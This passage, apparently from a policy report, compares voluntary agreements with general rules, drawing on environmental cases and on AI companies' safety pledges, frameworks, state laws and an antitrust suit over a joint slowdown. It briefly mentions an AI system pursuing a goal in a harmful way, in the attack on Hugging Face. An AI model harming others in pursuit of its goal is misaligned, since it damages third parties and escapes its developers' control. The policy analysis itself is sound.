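Most developers have no agreement with an attorney general, but all have made public statements about safety. If a statement is false, a state can sue under its general law on deceptive business practices, usually without proving that anyone lost money. The Florida Attorney General also took this approach in June 2026, suing OpenAI and its chief executive and alleging that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the suit mostly concerns harm to users, including self-harm, and combines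 deceptive practices claims with claims of negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

A deception claim works best against a statement of present fact. If a company says "we monitor all our tests" and it doesn't, the statement is false when the company makes it. A promise about the future, such as "we will pause training if our safeguards aren't ready", is harder to challenge. A company that meant the promise and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone, unless it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. Assurances such as "we take safety very seriously" are usually too vague to be false.

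If a signatory to the White House accord announced on 31 December that it had hired an external auditor when it had not, any state could act on the false statement. If it missed the accord's deadline and admitted it, there would be little to sue over.

A company can also withdraw a pledge openly. In 2018, after its employees protested against a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the commitment in early 2025. Wildeford uses this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* to argue that companies can drop voluntary commitments whenever they like, with few immediate consequences. Some of that flexibility is useful, since a pledge may turn out to be mistaken, but a pledge is weak if the firm expects to be able to drop it.

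Making promises enforceable can also lead companies to promise less. California's Senate Bill 53 exposes a large developer to penalties if it fails to follow its published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework written to comply with that law and with the EU's code. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and found it narrower and weaker:

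| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the critical level of capability | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | Work with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models in use only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |

The coalition criticizes OpenAI, and the company remains publicly committed to the older document. Still, a lawyer would advise any developer to keep the legally binding text short and the ambitious text voluntary.

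Even the binding text has to be interpreted before it can be enforced. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the new California law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that the company denied this. A developer that writes its own rules is also best placed to argue about what they mean.

### Broken pledges as negligence

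To win a negligence claim, someone who suffered a loss has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Wildeford explains that voluntary commitments matter because courts often look at what similar companies do to decide what care is reasonable. If most developers isolate dangerous tests, and experts agree that they should, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself. This could also apply to a company that never made the pledge, because the standard comes from the industry.

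Wildeford cites work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on three situations in which existing law might apply: a company carelessly develops a model that creates a damaging computer worm, its system pursues a goal in a harmful way, or the company fails to install reasonable safeguards against criminals. The attack on Hugging Face is close to the second, and Hugging Face, as the victim, would be the obvious plaintiff.

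A broken pledge helps such a claimant modestly, because it suggests that the company knew of the risk and thought the precaution feasible. But it doesn't prove negligence by itself. If several developers drop the same commitment, as Zhu's findings on their frameworks suggest could happen, the industry standard may fall too.

Negligence law also acts only after the damage. The prospect of paying compensation gives a company good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed everything the company owns. A company that runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in losses should count that as a cost of $100 billion. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so it would count the risk as a cost of $5 billion.

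### Facebook's orders

Facebook is one of the clearest American examples of what happens over time to an order written for one technology company. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others have it. Facebook settled without paying a fine, and the FTC made the order final in August 2012. The order required the company to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get users' express consent before sharing information beyond what their privacy settings allowed, and have an independent assessor check its privacy programme every two years for twenty years.

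The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek civil penalties from a company that violates an order. The order it negotiated with this firm therefore gave it a power over the firm that the general rule did not.

The checking failed, however. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC, as assessor, reported to the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. By then Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained users' data through a personality quiz. The public learned the scale of this in March 2018 from newspapers and a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

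In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, by far the largest privacy penalty the commission had ever obtained. It came to about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. Facebook's share price rose the day news of the amount got out, which suggests investors had feared worse.

The penalty would have looked smaller to a company deciding in 2012 how careful to be. If Facebook's managers had put the chance of a $5 billion fine at one in five, its expected cost would have been $1 billion. Facebook's annual revenue grew from about $5 billion in 2012 to $56 billion in 2018. Only part of that growth can have come from practices that the order prohibited, but a small part would have been enough to outweigh the expected fine.

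The new order imposed more requirements on how Facebook was run. The company had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, give its assessor more to examine, and review the privacy risks of every new product. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The White House accord similarly provides for an independent board committee and an external auditor, but its signatories face no penalty for a false report and are not bound by an order.

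Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the business model that had led to the violations and that it protected executives from liability. The majority answered that they had obtained more than a court was likely to award. Both arguments concern a weakness of negotiated outcomes, since the FTC had to offer terms that Facebook would accept instead of litigating for years.

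A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the second order too. It proposed to tighten the terms again, with a ban on making money from the data of users under 18, and Meta went to court to stop the changes.

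## What the measured results show

A firm can meet every term of an agreement without changing its behavior if the terms require only what it would have done anyway, as critics said of the German energy promise of 1996. Evidence that firms kept their promises is fairly easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether agreements work. A researcher also has to estimate what firms would have done without the agreement, which nobody can observe directly.

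### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of firms signs an agreement and cuts its emissions by 30% over five years. Fuel prices rise during the same period, and similar firms that signed nothing cut theirs by 20%, so the agreement seems to account for 10 percentage points of the cut. But if the firms that signed had already ordered new boilers that would have cut their emissions by 27% anyway, and signed because the target looked easy, the agreement accounts for only 3 points.

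Researchers call the boiler problem self-selection, because firms choose whether to be in the group researchers study. It can also hide a real effect. A city may press for an agreement with the factory that worries it most, whose emissions might otherwise have risen. If they stay level while emissions from cleaner factories fall, the agreement looks like a failure.

The effects of other policies acting at the same time are just as hard to separate. Japanese factories in the 1970s faced new national laws, two sudden oil price rises, a charge on sulphur emissions and cheap government loans for pollution equipment, as well as agreements with their cities. Any of these could have led a factory to burn less sulphur.

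When an agreement covers a whole industry, there may be no similar firms outside it for comparison. Researchers can then compare the industry only with its own past or with the same industry in another country.

In *Environmental Agreements* (1997), the European Environment Agency tried to measure the effects of six agreements, including ones on scrapped cars in France, packaging in Sweden and the chemical industry in the Netherlands. It had chosen recent agreements partly because they had fuller monitoring and reporting requirements. In most cases it still could not quantify the effect, because the data were unreliable and it could not work out what would have happened without the agreement. The environment had improved during some of the agreements, but the agency could not tell whether they were the cause. It was more confident about softer benefits, such as shared information and better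 environmental management inside companies.

### The evidence on firm-specific agreements

The most careful study of a firm-specific agreement concerns power stations in Osaka prefecture, Japan. From 1974 the national government charged large factories for the sulphur oxides they emitted and used the money to compensate people made ill by air pollution. That May, the prefecture also signed a pollution control agreement with Kansai Electric Power, the regional power company. Emissions fell, but economists disagreed about whether the charge was the cause.

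In *A Socio-Economic Evaluation of the SOx-charge in Japan*, Matsuno and Ueta worked out what the company would have done if it had cared only about cost. For Sakaikou, the area's largest thermal power station, they listed the prices of each fuel and of smoke-cleaning equipment, and how much sulphur each option would emit. A company facing only the charge would reduce its emissions until the next reduction cost more than it saved in charges.

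In 1975 the charge alone would have led the company to cut emissions only to about 15 cubic metres of sulphur oxides per kilolitre of fuel. The agreement limited the sulphur in the station's fuel to 0.16%, which is equivalent to about 1 cubic metre per kilolitre. Actual emissions were 0.95 cubic metres per kilolitre, so the charge had no effect, and Matsuno and Ueta credited the agreement.

In the same calculation for 1980, neither the agreement nor the national limits made any difference. By then Kansai Electric was buying liquefied natural gas, which contains almost no sulphur, under a long-term contract with Indonesia. The gas had become cheaper than oil, so a company that cared only about cost would have burned as much of it as it could get. Although the agreement had been decisive in 1975 and the company kept to it throughout, an evaluator who compared emissions before the agreement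 with those of 1980 would have been wrong to credit it with the whole fall.

The size of the effect in 1975 also depends on the comparison. From 1978 Japan fully enforced a general limit on total sulphur emissions from each large plant in the worst-polluted areas. At Sakaikou's 1975 operating level, that limit would have allowed about 1.6 cubic metres per kilolitre. The agreement cut emissions by 94% compared with the charge alone, and by 40% compared with the later limit. The 40% is probably the fairer measure of what the agreement added in the long run.

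This method has weaknesses. Matsuno and Ueta calculated the alternative instead of observing it, and they assumed that the company would always choose the cheapest option. A utility facing angry neighbours might have bought cleaner fuel even without the charge or the agreement. The study also covers only one company, while Japanese local governments have signed tens of thousands of agreements. Matsuno later surveyed far more of them and credited such agreements with controlling much of the country's traditional industrial pollution, but the surveys relied on questionnaires.

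In *Ecological modernization in Japan*, however, Elliott and Okubo (2016) found that the number of new agreements companies signed with municipalities nationwide each year had no statistically significant effect on pollution control spending per firm. They allowed for unemployment, interest rates, how fully factories were using their capacity, and whether the year came after Japan's Basic Environment Law of 1993.

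The analysis used only 21 yearly observations between 1970 and 1998, which is very few for separating several causes. In the estimate, 10% more new agreements went with about 1% more spending per firm. The margin of error runs from roughly 3% less spending to 6% more, so the data are consistent with either a useful effect or none. For total spending, the estimated effect was positive in the simplest calculation and negative after adjusting for the other factors.

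The count is also crude, as Elliott and Okubo acknowledge. An agreement with a village landfill counts as much as one with a steelworks. Each agreement affects the total only in the year the parties sign it, though it may bind the company for decades. The spending figures come from a survey of companies with more than 10 billion yen in capital and cover investments such as equipment for removing sulphur from smoke. EPDC at Isogo and Kansai Electric at Sakaikou met their terms largely by buying cleaner fuel, which would not appear in those figures.

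However, Elliott and Okubo got broadly similar results when they used pollution in place of spending, so the fuel problem can't be the whole explanation. They also found that spending was higher after the 1993 law and that low-interest government loans had a small positive effect. The finding about the law needs the same caution, because a variable that marks every year after 1993 also captures anything else that changed around then.

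The Osaka and national studies are consistent with each other, because a strict agreement can have a large effect on one power station while the average agreement has an effect too small to detect in national statistics. Some agreements contained little more than general promises, and many more may have set requirements that national law was about to impose anyway. Comparing many plants that signed agreements with similar plants that didn't could show the effect of a typical Japanese agreement, but nobody has done this yet.

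The American evidence is no stronger, because Project XL's measured reductions came from only three projects and depend on negotiated baselines. So the case for firm-specific agreements is based on a few well-documented successes in places that may not have been typical.

### Sector-wide agreements

Economists have better data on agreements with whole industries. By 1996 the Netherlands had more than 100 of these agreements, which the Dutch call covenants. Hans Bressers and colleagues compared covenants with one another and judged them fairly favourably. Their comparison can suggest why one covenant did better than another, but it doesn't include firms without a covenant, so it can't show how Dutch industry would have fared under a tax or a statute.

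#### Britain's Climate Change Agreements

Britain provided a better test in 2001, when it introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use. Energy-intensive industries could pay only 20% of the tax if they accepted targets for energy use or carbon emissions. The government made these Climate Change Agreements with 48 industry associations. They covered about 12,000 sites (nearly all those eligible) and almost 44% of British industry's emissions. Most firms chose a target per unit of output, which let their total emissions grow if they produced more.

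The agreements appeared to do very well, with emissions in the first two years far below the targets. Firms that missed their targets could buy emission permits, but few permits were traded and their price stayed low. If the targets had been hard to meet, firms would have competed for permits and pushed up the price. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer concluded in the magazine Resources that the agreements achieved only a little more than business as usual would have.

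Ralf Martin, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner studied the same policy in a 2014 paper, *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, using official data on individual plants to compare those that paid the full tax with those that had an agreement and paid a fifth of it. The two groups already differed, since heavy energy users had more to gain from the discount. The economists therefore used the eligibility rules, which depended on the kind of pollution regulation a plant was subject to. That had little to do with the plant's plans for saving energy, so it offered a way to separate the effect of the policy from the firms' own choices.

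Plants that paid the full tax cut their electricity use and the energy they needed per unit of output by roughly a fifth, compared with plants that had agreements. Martin and colleagues found no sign that the tax had reduced employment or closed plants. The government had therefore given up a tax that worked in return for targets that required much less. But the study compares the agreements with the tax, so it doesn't show that the agreements did worse than no policy.

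Mayr and Agnolucci re-examined these agreements in *Heterogeneous Impacts in Voluntary Agreements* (2023). They used a method called changes-in-changes, which estimates effects at different points in the range of firms, whereas most studies estimate one average. They found that the impact varied from firm to firm. An average can hide this variation, because an agreement that requires large changes from a few lagging firms and none from the rest may have the same average effect as one that requires small changes from every firm.

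#### The car makers' promise

In 1998 the European car makers' association promised the European Commission that the average new car sold in 2008 would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, a quarter less than the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009.

The industry started reasonably well and then fell behind. By 2004 the average was about 163 grams. Manufacturers had taken nine years to achieve half the reduction and had four years left for the other half, so they would have had to cut emissions more than twice as fast as before. Some of the early progress had come from buyers switching to diesel cars, which several countries encouraged by taxing diesel lightly. In February 2007 the Commission decided that the voluntary approach had not worked and announced that it would propose a law. The average in 2008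 was about 154 grams.

The promise had two weaknesses that other sector-wide agreements share. It set one target for the whole industry without dividing it among manufacturers, so no company was clearly at fault when the industry missed it. The only penalty was the threat of a law, and that law came into force more than a decade after the promise.

The EU law of 2009 set a fleet average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of the cars it sold. A company that missed its target by more than a few grams had to pay 95 euros per car registered for each further gram. By 2015 the official average had fallen to about 120 grams, below the target. Emissions on the road fell much less, because the gap between laboratory tests and real driving widened.

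### Open programmes and the case comparison

The American 33/50 programme beat its goal of halving releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. But the EPA started the programme in 1991 and measured progress from 1988, so the total included reductions companies had made before it existed. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required some of the cuts.

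Several detailed studies still linked joining 33/50 to larger reductions. A later study left out two of the program's 17 chemicals, both covered by the Montreal Protocol, and found that companies that joined had higher emissions than they would have had otherwise. The link to larger reductions is therefore not secure. Companies also had reasons for joining that were unrelated to new reductions, including recognition for work they had already started.

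Morgenstern and Pizer edited a book, *Reality Check*, in which different researchers evaluated 33/50 and six energy or climate programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of the six was aimed at Californian households. The other cases concern industry:

| Programme | Form | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50, United States | Open programme | Up to 28% | Other laws, and the two chemicals |
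| Energy agreements, Denmark | Open programme with a tax rebate | 2% to 8% | The highest figure comes from a small number of firms |
| Climate Change Agreements, Britain | Sector-wide, with a tax discount | Under 10% | Easy targets |
| Keidanren plan, Japan | Targets set by 58 business associations | Under 10% | A slow economy also held down emissions |
| Cement industry, Germany | Sector-wide declaration | About the same progress as in the previous two decades | Data from one industry only |
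| Climate Wise, United States | Open programme | None after two years | Firms may have switched from fuel to electricity |

The energy programmes typically achieved reductions of about 5%, which Morgenstern and Pizer regard as close to the most such programmes can deliver. They find it hard to recommend voluntary programmes to a government that wants major changes in behaviour, though they don't dismiss 5%, which is about what some countries first attempted under the Kyoto climate treaty.

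The most useful finding is that the tax discounts in Britain and Denmark attracted many more participants, though they raised the effect on each participant only slightly. If a programme cuts emissions by 5% among the firms that join, and a fifth of the industry joins, the industry's emissions fall by 1%. If nearly everyone joins, they fall by almost 5%. A discount or threat can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't make any single firm try much harder.

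The OECD reached a harsher conclusion in 2003, after adding new case studies to its earlier work. It found that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". Negotiated targets are rarely efficient, meaning that they rarely achieve a given improvement at the lowest total cost, because officials don't know which firms could cut pollution most cheaply. The OECD's conclusion covers voluntary approaches as a group and fits the evidence on sector-wide agreements and open programmes well. It is weaker evidence about firm-specific agreements like Osaka's, which had stricter terms and a single company to hold responsible.

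### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

No one can estimate the effects of AI companies' promises in these ways, because the promises are too recent and the disasters they are meant to prevent are too rare. So far, researchers have measured whether companies kept their promises.

The largest study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House collected from AI companies. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The study broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them for each of the 16 companies using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on about 76%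 of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, which matters a great deal if a model is dangerous. They averaged 17% (the paper gives a higher figure in one place, but 17% matches the companies' individual scores), and 11 of the 16 had no public evidence of doing any of the three things they had promised. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but half of them didn't make models that produce images or sound, and most of those got full marks automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%.

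These scores could be too low or too high. A company that protected its weights carefully but kept quiet about it would have scored zero, and secrecy about security is sometimes sensible. But Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step, because the wording was vague. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse.

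The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the second group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the commitments already matched how the first group worked. Researchers met the same self-selection problem with 33/50.

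Sixteen companies had promised to share information about risks with governments, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for it. Each had signed its own testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, while there was no evidence that the other fourteen had a channel for keeping the promise. Two companies are too few to prove much, and both may have been more willing than the rest from the start, but a written agreement with a named agency at least gave outsiders something to check.

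Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as keeping them and require companies to publish it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or kinds of company, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that hardly trains models to guard its model weights.

### Scoring the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The number of signatories later rose to twenty.

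In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, reported that most of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had missed at least one part of the commitment. More companies have published since then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six, because it puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM has published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR has analysed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories (60%).

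A published framework may still promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored 34% and OpenAI's 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest score, 8%.

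The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a young industry would be expected to do badly against nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its competitors. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where a company could have scored 75% by copying others and the median was 20%. Companies can base governance on long-established practice elsewhere, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

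The scores measure the companies' documents, not their conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. An early draft of that framework contained numerical limits, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests, and the final version left them out. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

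The Future of Life Institute also looked at conduct in its July 2026 index. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including the Seoul commitments, and gave no company more than a C+ overall. Its grades for safety frameworks allow a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that did not. Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which signed but have not published a framework, received an F and a D-. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, received the same two grades. Four companies are too few to prove that signing makes no difference, but a signature alone did not help outsiders judge which were safer.

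The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold. All four had signed the commitments at Seoul, where the most demanding term was a promise not to develop or deploy such a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said that they could support a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The companies have therefore kept the easier promises, such as publishing and testing, better than the one that could make them lose their place in the market.

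### Where agreements did best

Few of these studies were designed to compare conditions, so what follows is partly inference from a few cases. The agreements with the largest measured effects dealt with local pollution that harmed people nearby. Morgenstern and Pizer suggest this as one reason 33/50 seemed to do more than the climate programmes, since toxic chemicals can make neighbours ill while carbon dioxide spreads around the world. The residents of Osaka and Yokohama likewise had a strong reason to keep pressing for less pollution.

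Their other reason is the kind of change a firm has to make. A factory can often stop a toxic release by adding equipment at the end of the process, without changing how it produces. Cutting carbon dioxide usually means using less energy, which firms already try to do because energy costs money. Similarly, an AI developer can add a filter that blocks dangerous answers to a finished model, but delaying the next model interferes with its business. On this evidence, an agreement is more likely to get a developer to adopt good filters and tests than to pause.

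Agreements also worked better when they required something that officials could measure and that the market would not have delivered. The Osaka agreement limited the sulphur content of fuel, which made a difference in 1975, when clean fuel was expensive, but achieved nothing further once clean fuel became cheap. An agreement with an AI developer could similarly lose its effect if competitors' customers began to insist on the safeguards it required, or if better safeguards made those obsolete. The authority would then need to ask for something new.

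Bracke (2008), in *New ways of governing environmental pollution from business*, comes closest to a systematic comparison. Working with Marc De Clercq, he examined 12 European agreements between governments and industry associations, and tested four possible explanations for how well they had performed:

- the country's traditional style of policymaking
- whether the government had an alternative policy available
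- how the industry was organised
- how much its firms competed

The organisation of the industry and the alternative policy mattered most. Twelve cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed, but the result fits the other evidence. Osaka's power stations belonged to one company, while the car makers' association had to represent many rivals. The Danish government could take back a firm's tax rebate, whereas the German cement industry at first faced no threat of regulation.

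Frontier AI meets one of these conditions because the industry consists of a few large companies, so officials can easily identify who is responsible for a breach. It mostly fails the other in the United States, where Congress is not close to passing a federal law. Bracke points out that governments can change this condition themselves by preparing the alternative before they negotiate. They have much less control over how an industry is organised.

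He also studied the effects of a law that the Flemish government, in northern Belgium, passed to make its agreements with industry more binding. The agreements became more formal and more alike, and officials used them more deliberately. But companies were less enthusiastic, especially in the first years, and the law reduced the speed and flexibility that had made agreements attractive. A government that made agreements with AI developers enforceable could expect some of the same reluctance, and would need to give them a stronger reason to sign.

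## What general rules do better, and how the two are combined

A general rule would cover firms that refuse to sign an agreement and firms that don't exist yet, while even a strict agreement leaves them out. A few missing firms make a modest difference in most industries, but they could matter much more in frontier AI, where one careless developer might cause a disaster by itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that signing an agreement cuts a developer's chance to 0.1%. With no agreements, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 10%. If all ten sign, it falls to about 1%. If only six sign, the chance is about 4.5%, and the four that didn't sign account for almost nine-tenths of that.

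### Firms that do not sign

The White House accord has six signatories, all American. Microsoft and Amazon both joined the Seoul commitments of 2024, but neither signed the accord.

A government that wants more firms to sign an agreement will usually have to ask less of them. The Seoul commitments attracted a wider group. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories, including companies from France, Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Joining was easy because each company chose its own danger thresholds and could withhold information that was too commercially sensitive. Several signatories published no framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined.

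Developers that publish their models' weights are especially hard to cover by agreement. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, and American officials have little leverage over them. A general rule can at least cover the American companies that host these models or build them into their products.

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and it does not exempt the most powerful open-weight models from its duties on serious risks. Fining a company with no staff or assets in Europe would still be difficult, and neither a law nor an agreement would do much about someone running a downloaded model at home.

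Japanese cities had less trouble with firms that refused to sign agreements, because those firms still had to meet national limits. In 1964 these limits were loose, allowing more than four times as much sulphur dioxide in flue gas as Yokohama wanted. National standards became much stricter after 1970, so a factory that refused then was held to limits closer to what the city wanted.

Supporters of agreements can fairly reply that an agreement needn't cover every developer if the law already sets a decent minimum. But the United States has no federal minimum for frontier models, and the main state laws leave each developer to write its own safety policy. An American developer that refuses to sign an agreement therefore largely decides for itself how to handle safety.

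### Competitors who gain by staying out

A developer that accepts strict terms may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $50 million in postponed sales if its rivals wait too, but $300 million if they release their models in the meantime. A general rule that makes everyone wait costs each developer $50 million. To get one developer to do the same extra month of testing through an agreement, the government would have to offer a benefit or threaten a penalty worth $300 million.

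Advocates of mandatory standards argue that competition also weakens a standard after a firm has agreed to it. A developer may see a danger in its own model but be unable to act alone without falling behind. Each time a rival gets ahead, the developer has a reason to ask for looser terms, and officials who want their country's companies to win have a reason to agree.

People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The companies have also retreated from their own promises to pause, which fits the argument. But they made those promises alone, and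 no frontier developer has yet signed an enforceable agreement with strict limits on its models, so we don't know how well one would hold.

An agreement could partly solve this by making a developer's duty conditional on its main rivals accepting the same duty. In the example, that would bring the cost of waiting back down to $50 million. But a single refusal would then release every developer, which would give the last one to sign a very strong bargaining position.

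Like a negotiated agreement, a general rule has limited reach abroad. An American statute on testing wouldn't make a Chinese laboratory wait, and companies can use that argument with legislators as easily as with negotiators.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Developers could also try to solve the problem themselves by agreeing to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had made such an agreement. The four want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that slower progress would make the subscriptions less valuable.

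Most of the alleged coordination happened in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the same day Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed with him. Huamani reports that the complaint traces the alleged agreement to the employees' statement in July.

The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They don't object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies, which is similar to what critics said about the accord.

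The plaintiffs first have to prove that there was an agreement, and several chief executives praising the same idea on one day may not be enough. If they do prove it, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

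Encouragement from the White House may not protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus gasoline to support its price. They argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it, but the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The accord is probably safer than a joint slowdown, because a promise to hire an auditor doesn't limit what a company sells.

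Amodei had anticipated the problem. His essay suggested that the government mediate between the laboratories "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Both positions make sense if the two men had different kinds of cooperation in mind, since sharing test methods is unlikely to cause legal trouble but agreeing on release dates could.

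Congress has allowed narrow waivers before. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that join a voluntary agreement supervised by the government can use it as a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A similar waiver could make a group agreement on AI safety lawful, though the companies might use the meetings to limit competition in other ways.

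A statute avoids the problem because it gives each developer a duty to the government without requiring any promise to a rival. Separate agreements with individual developers mostly avoid it too, unless officials use them to pass promises from one developer to another.

### Equal treatment, closed talks and capture

A general rule is public, so firms know that their rivals must follow the same text. Under separate agreements, a developer may not know what the government asked of its competitors. CAISI, for example, has published none of its agreements with the five companies it tests. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a company got lenient terms because its model was safer or because it had better lawyers.

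The lack of transparency that Schneider criticised in Japan is partly procedural. When a US agency writes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. Officials who negotiate an agreement in private don't have to do any of this. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a study of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, argues that the public rulemaking process helps prevent capture.

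A rule that is the same for every developer can still burden small ones more. An outside audit costing $2 million is a trivial expense for Google but a tenth of revenue for a company that brings in $20 million. Legislators can adjust for this by dividing firms into tiers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, varied its duties by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Khan points out that such duties still work as a "tollbooth" when a start-up grows into the top tier.

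Legislators also bargain with industry over general rules, and state AI legislation shows how much they concede. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

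Mandatory outside evaluation had a similar history. The first version of New York's bill required it, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to Senate Bill 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS concludes that the toughest approaches failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

So general rules are open to capture too. But anyone can compare two versions of a bill and see what was cut, which is how CSIS traced these changes. Nobody outside the talks could do the same for CAISI's agreements. A government could make such agreements easier to check by publishing the drafts, or at least the final texts with trade secrets removed.

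### The case for self-regulation

Some people think that neither a statute nor a strict agreement is needed yet. Londono sees the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard, and Duball describes the administration as committed to that approach. Part of the argument for waiting is that companies understand their models better than officials do and can change a policy within days of discovering that a test doesn't work. A legislature that acted too early might put the wrong test into law for years.

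Self-regulation also supplied most of the ideas that later became law. CSIS found the same four requirements throughout the rules it compared:

- to write a safety framework
- to publish it, sometimes with parts removed
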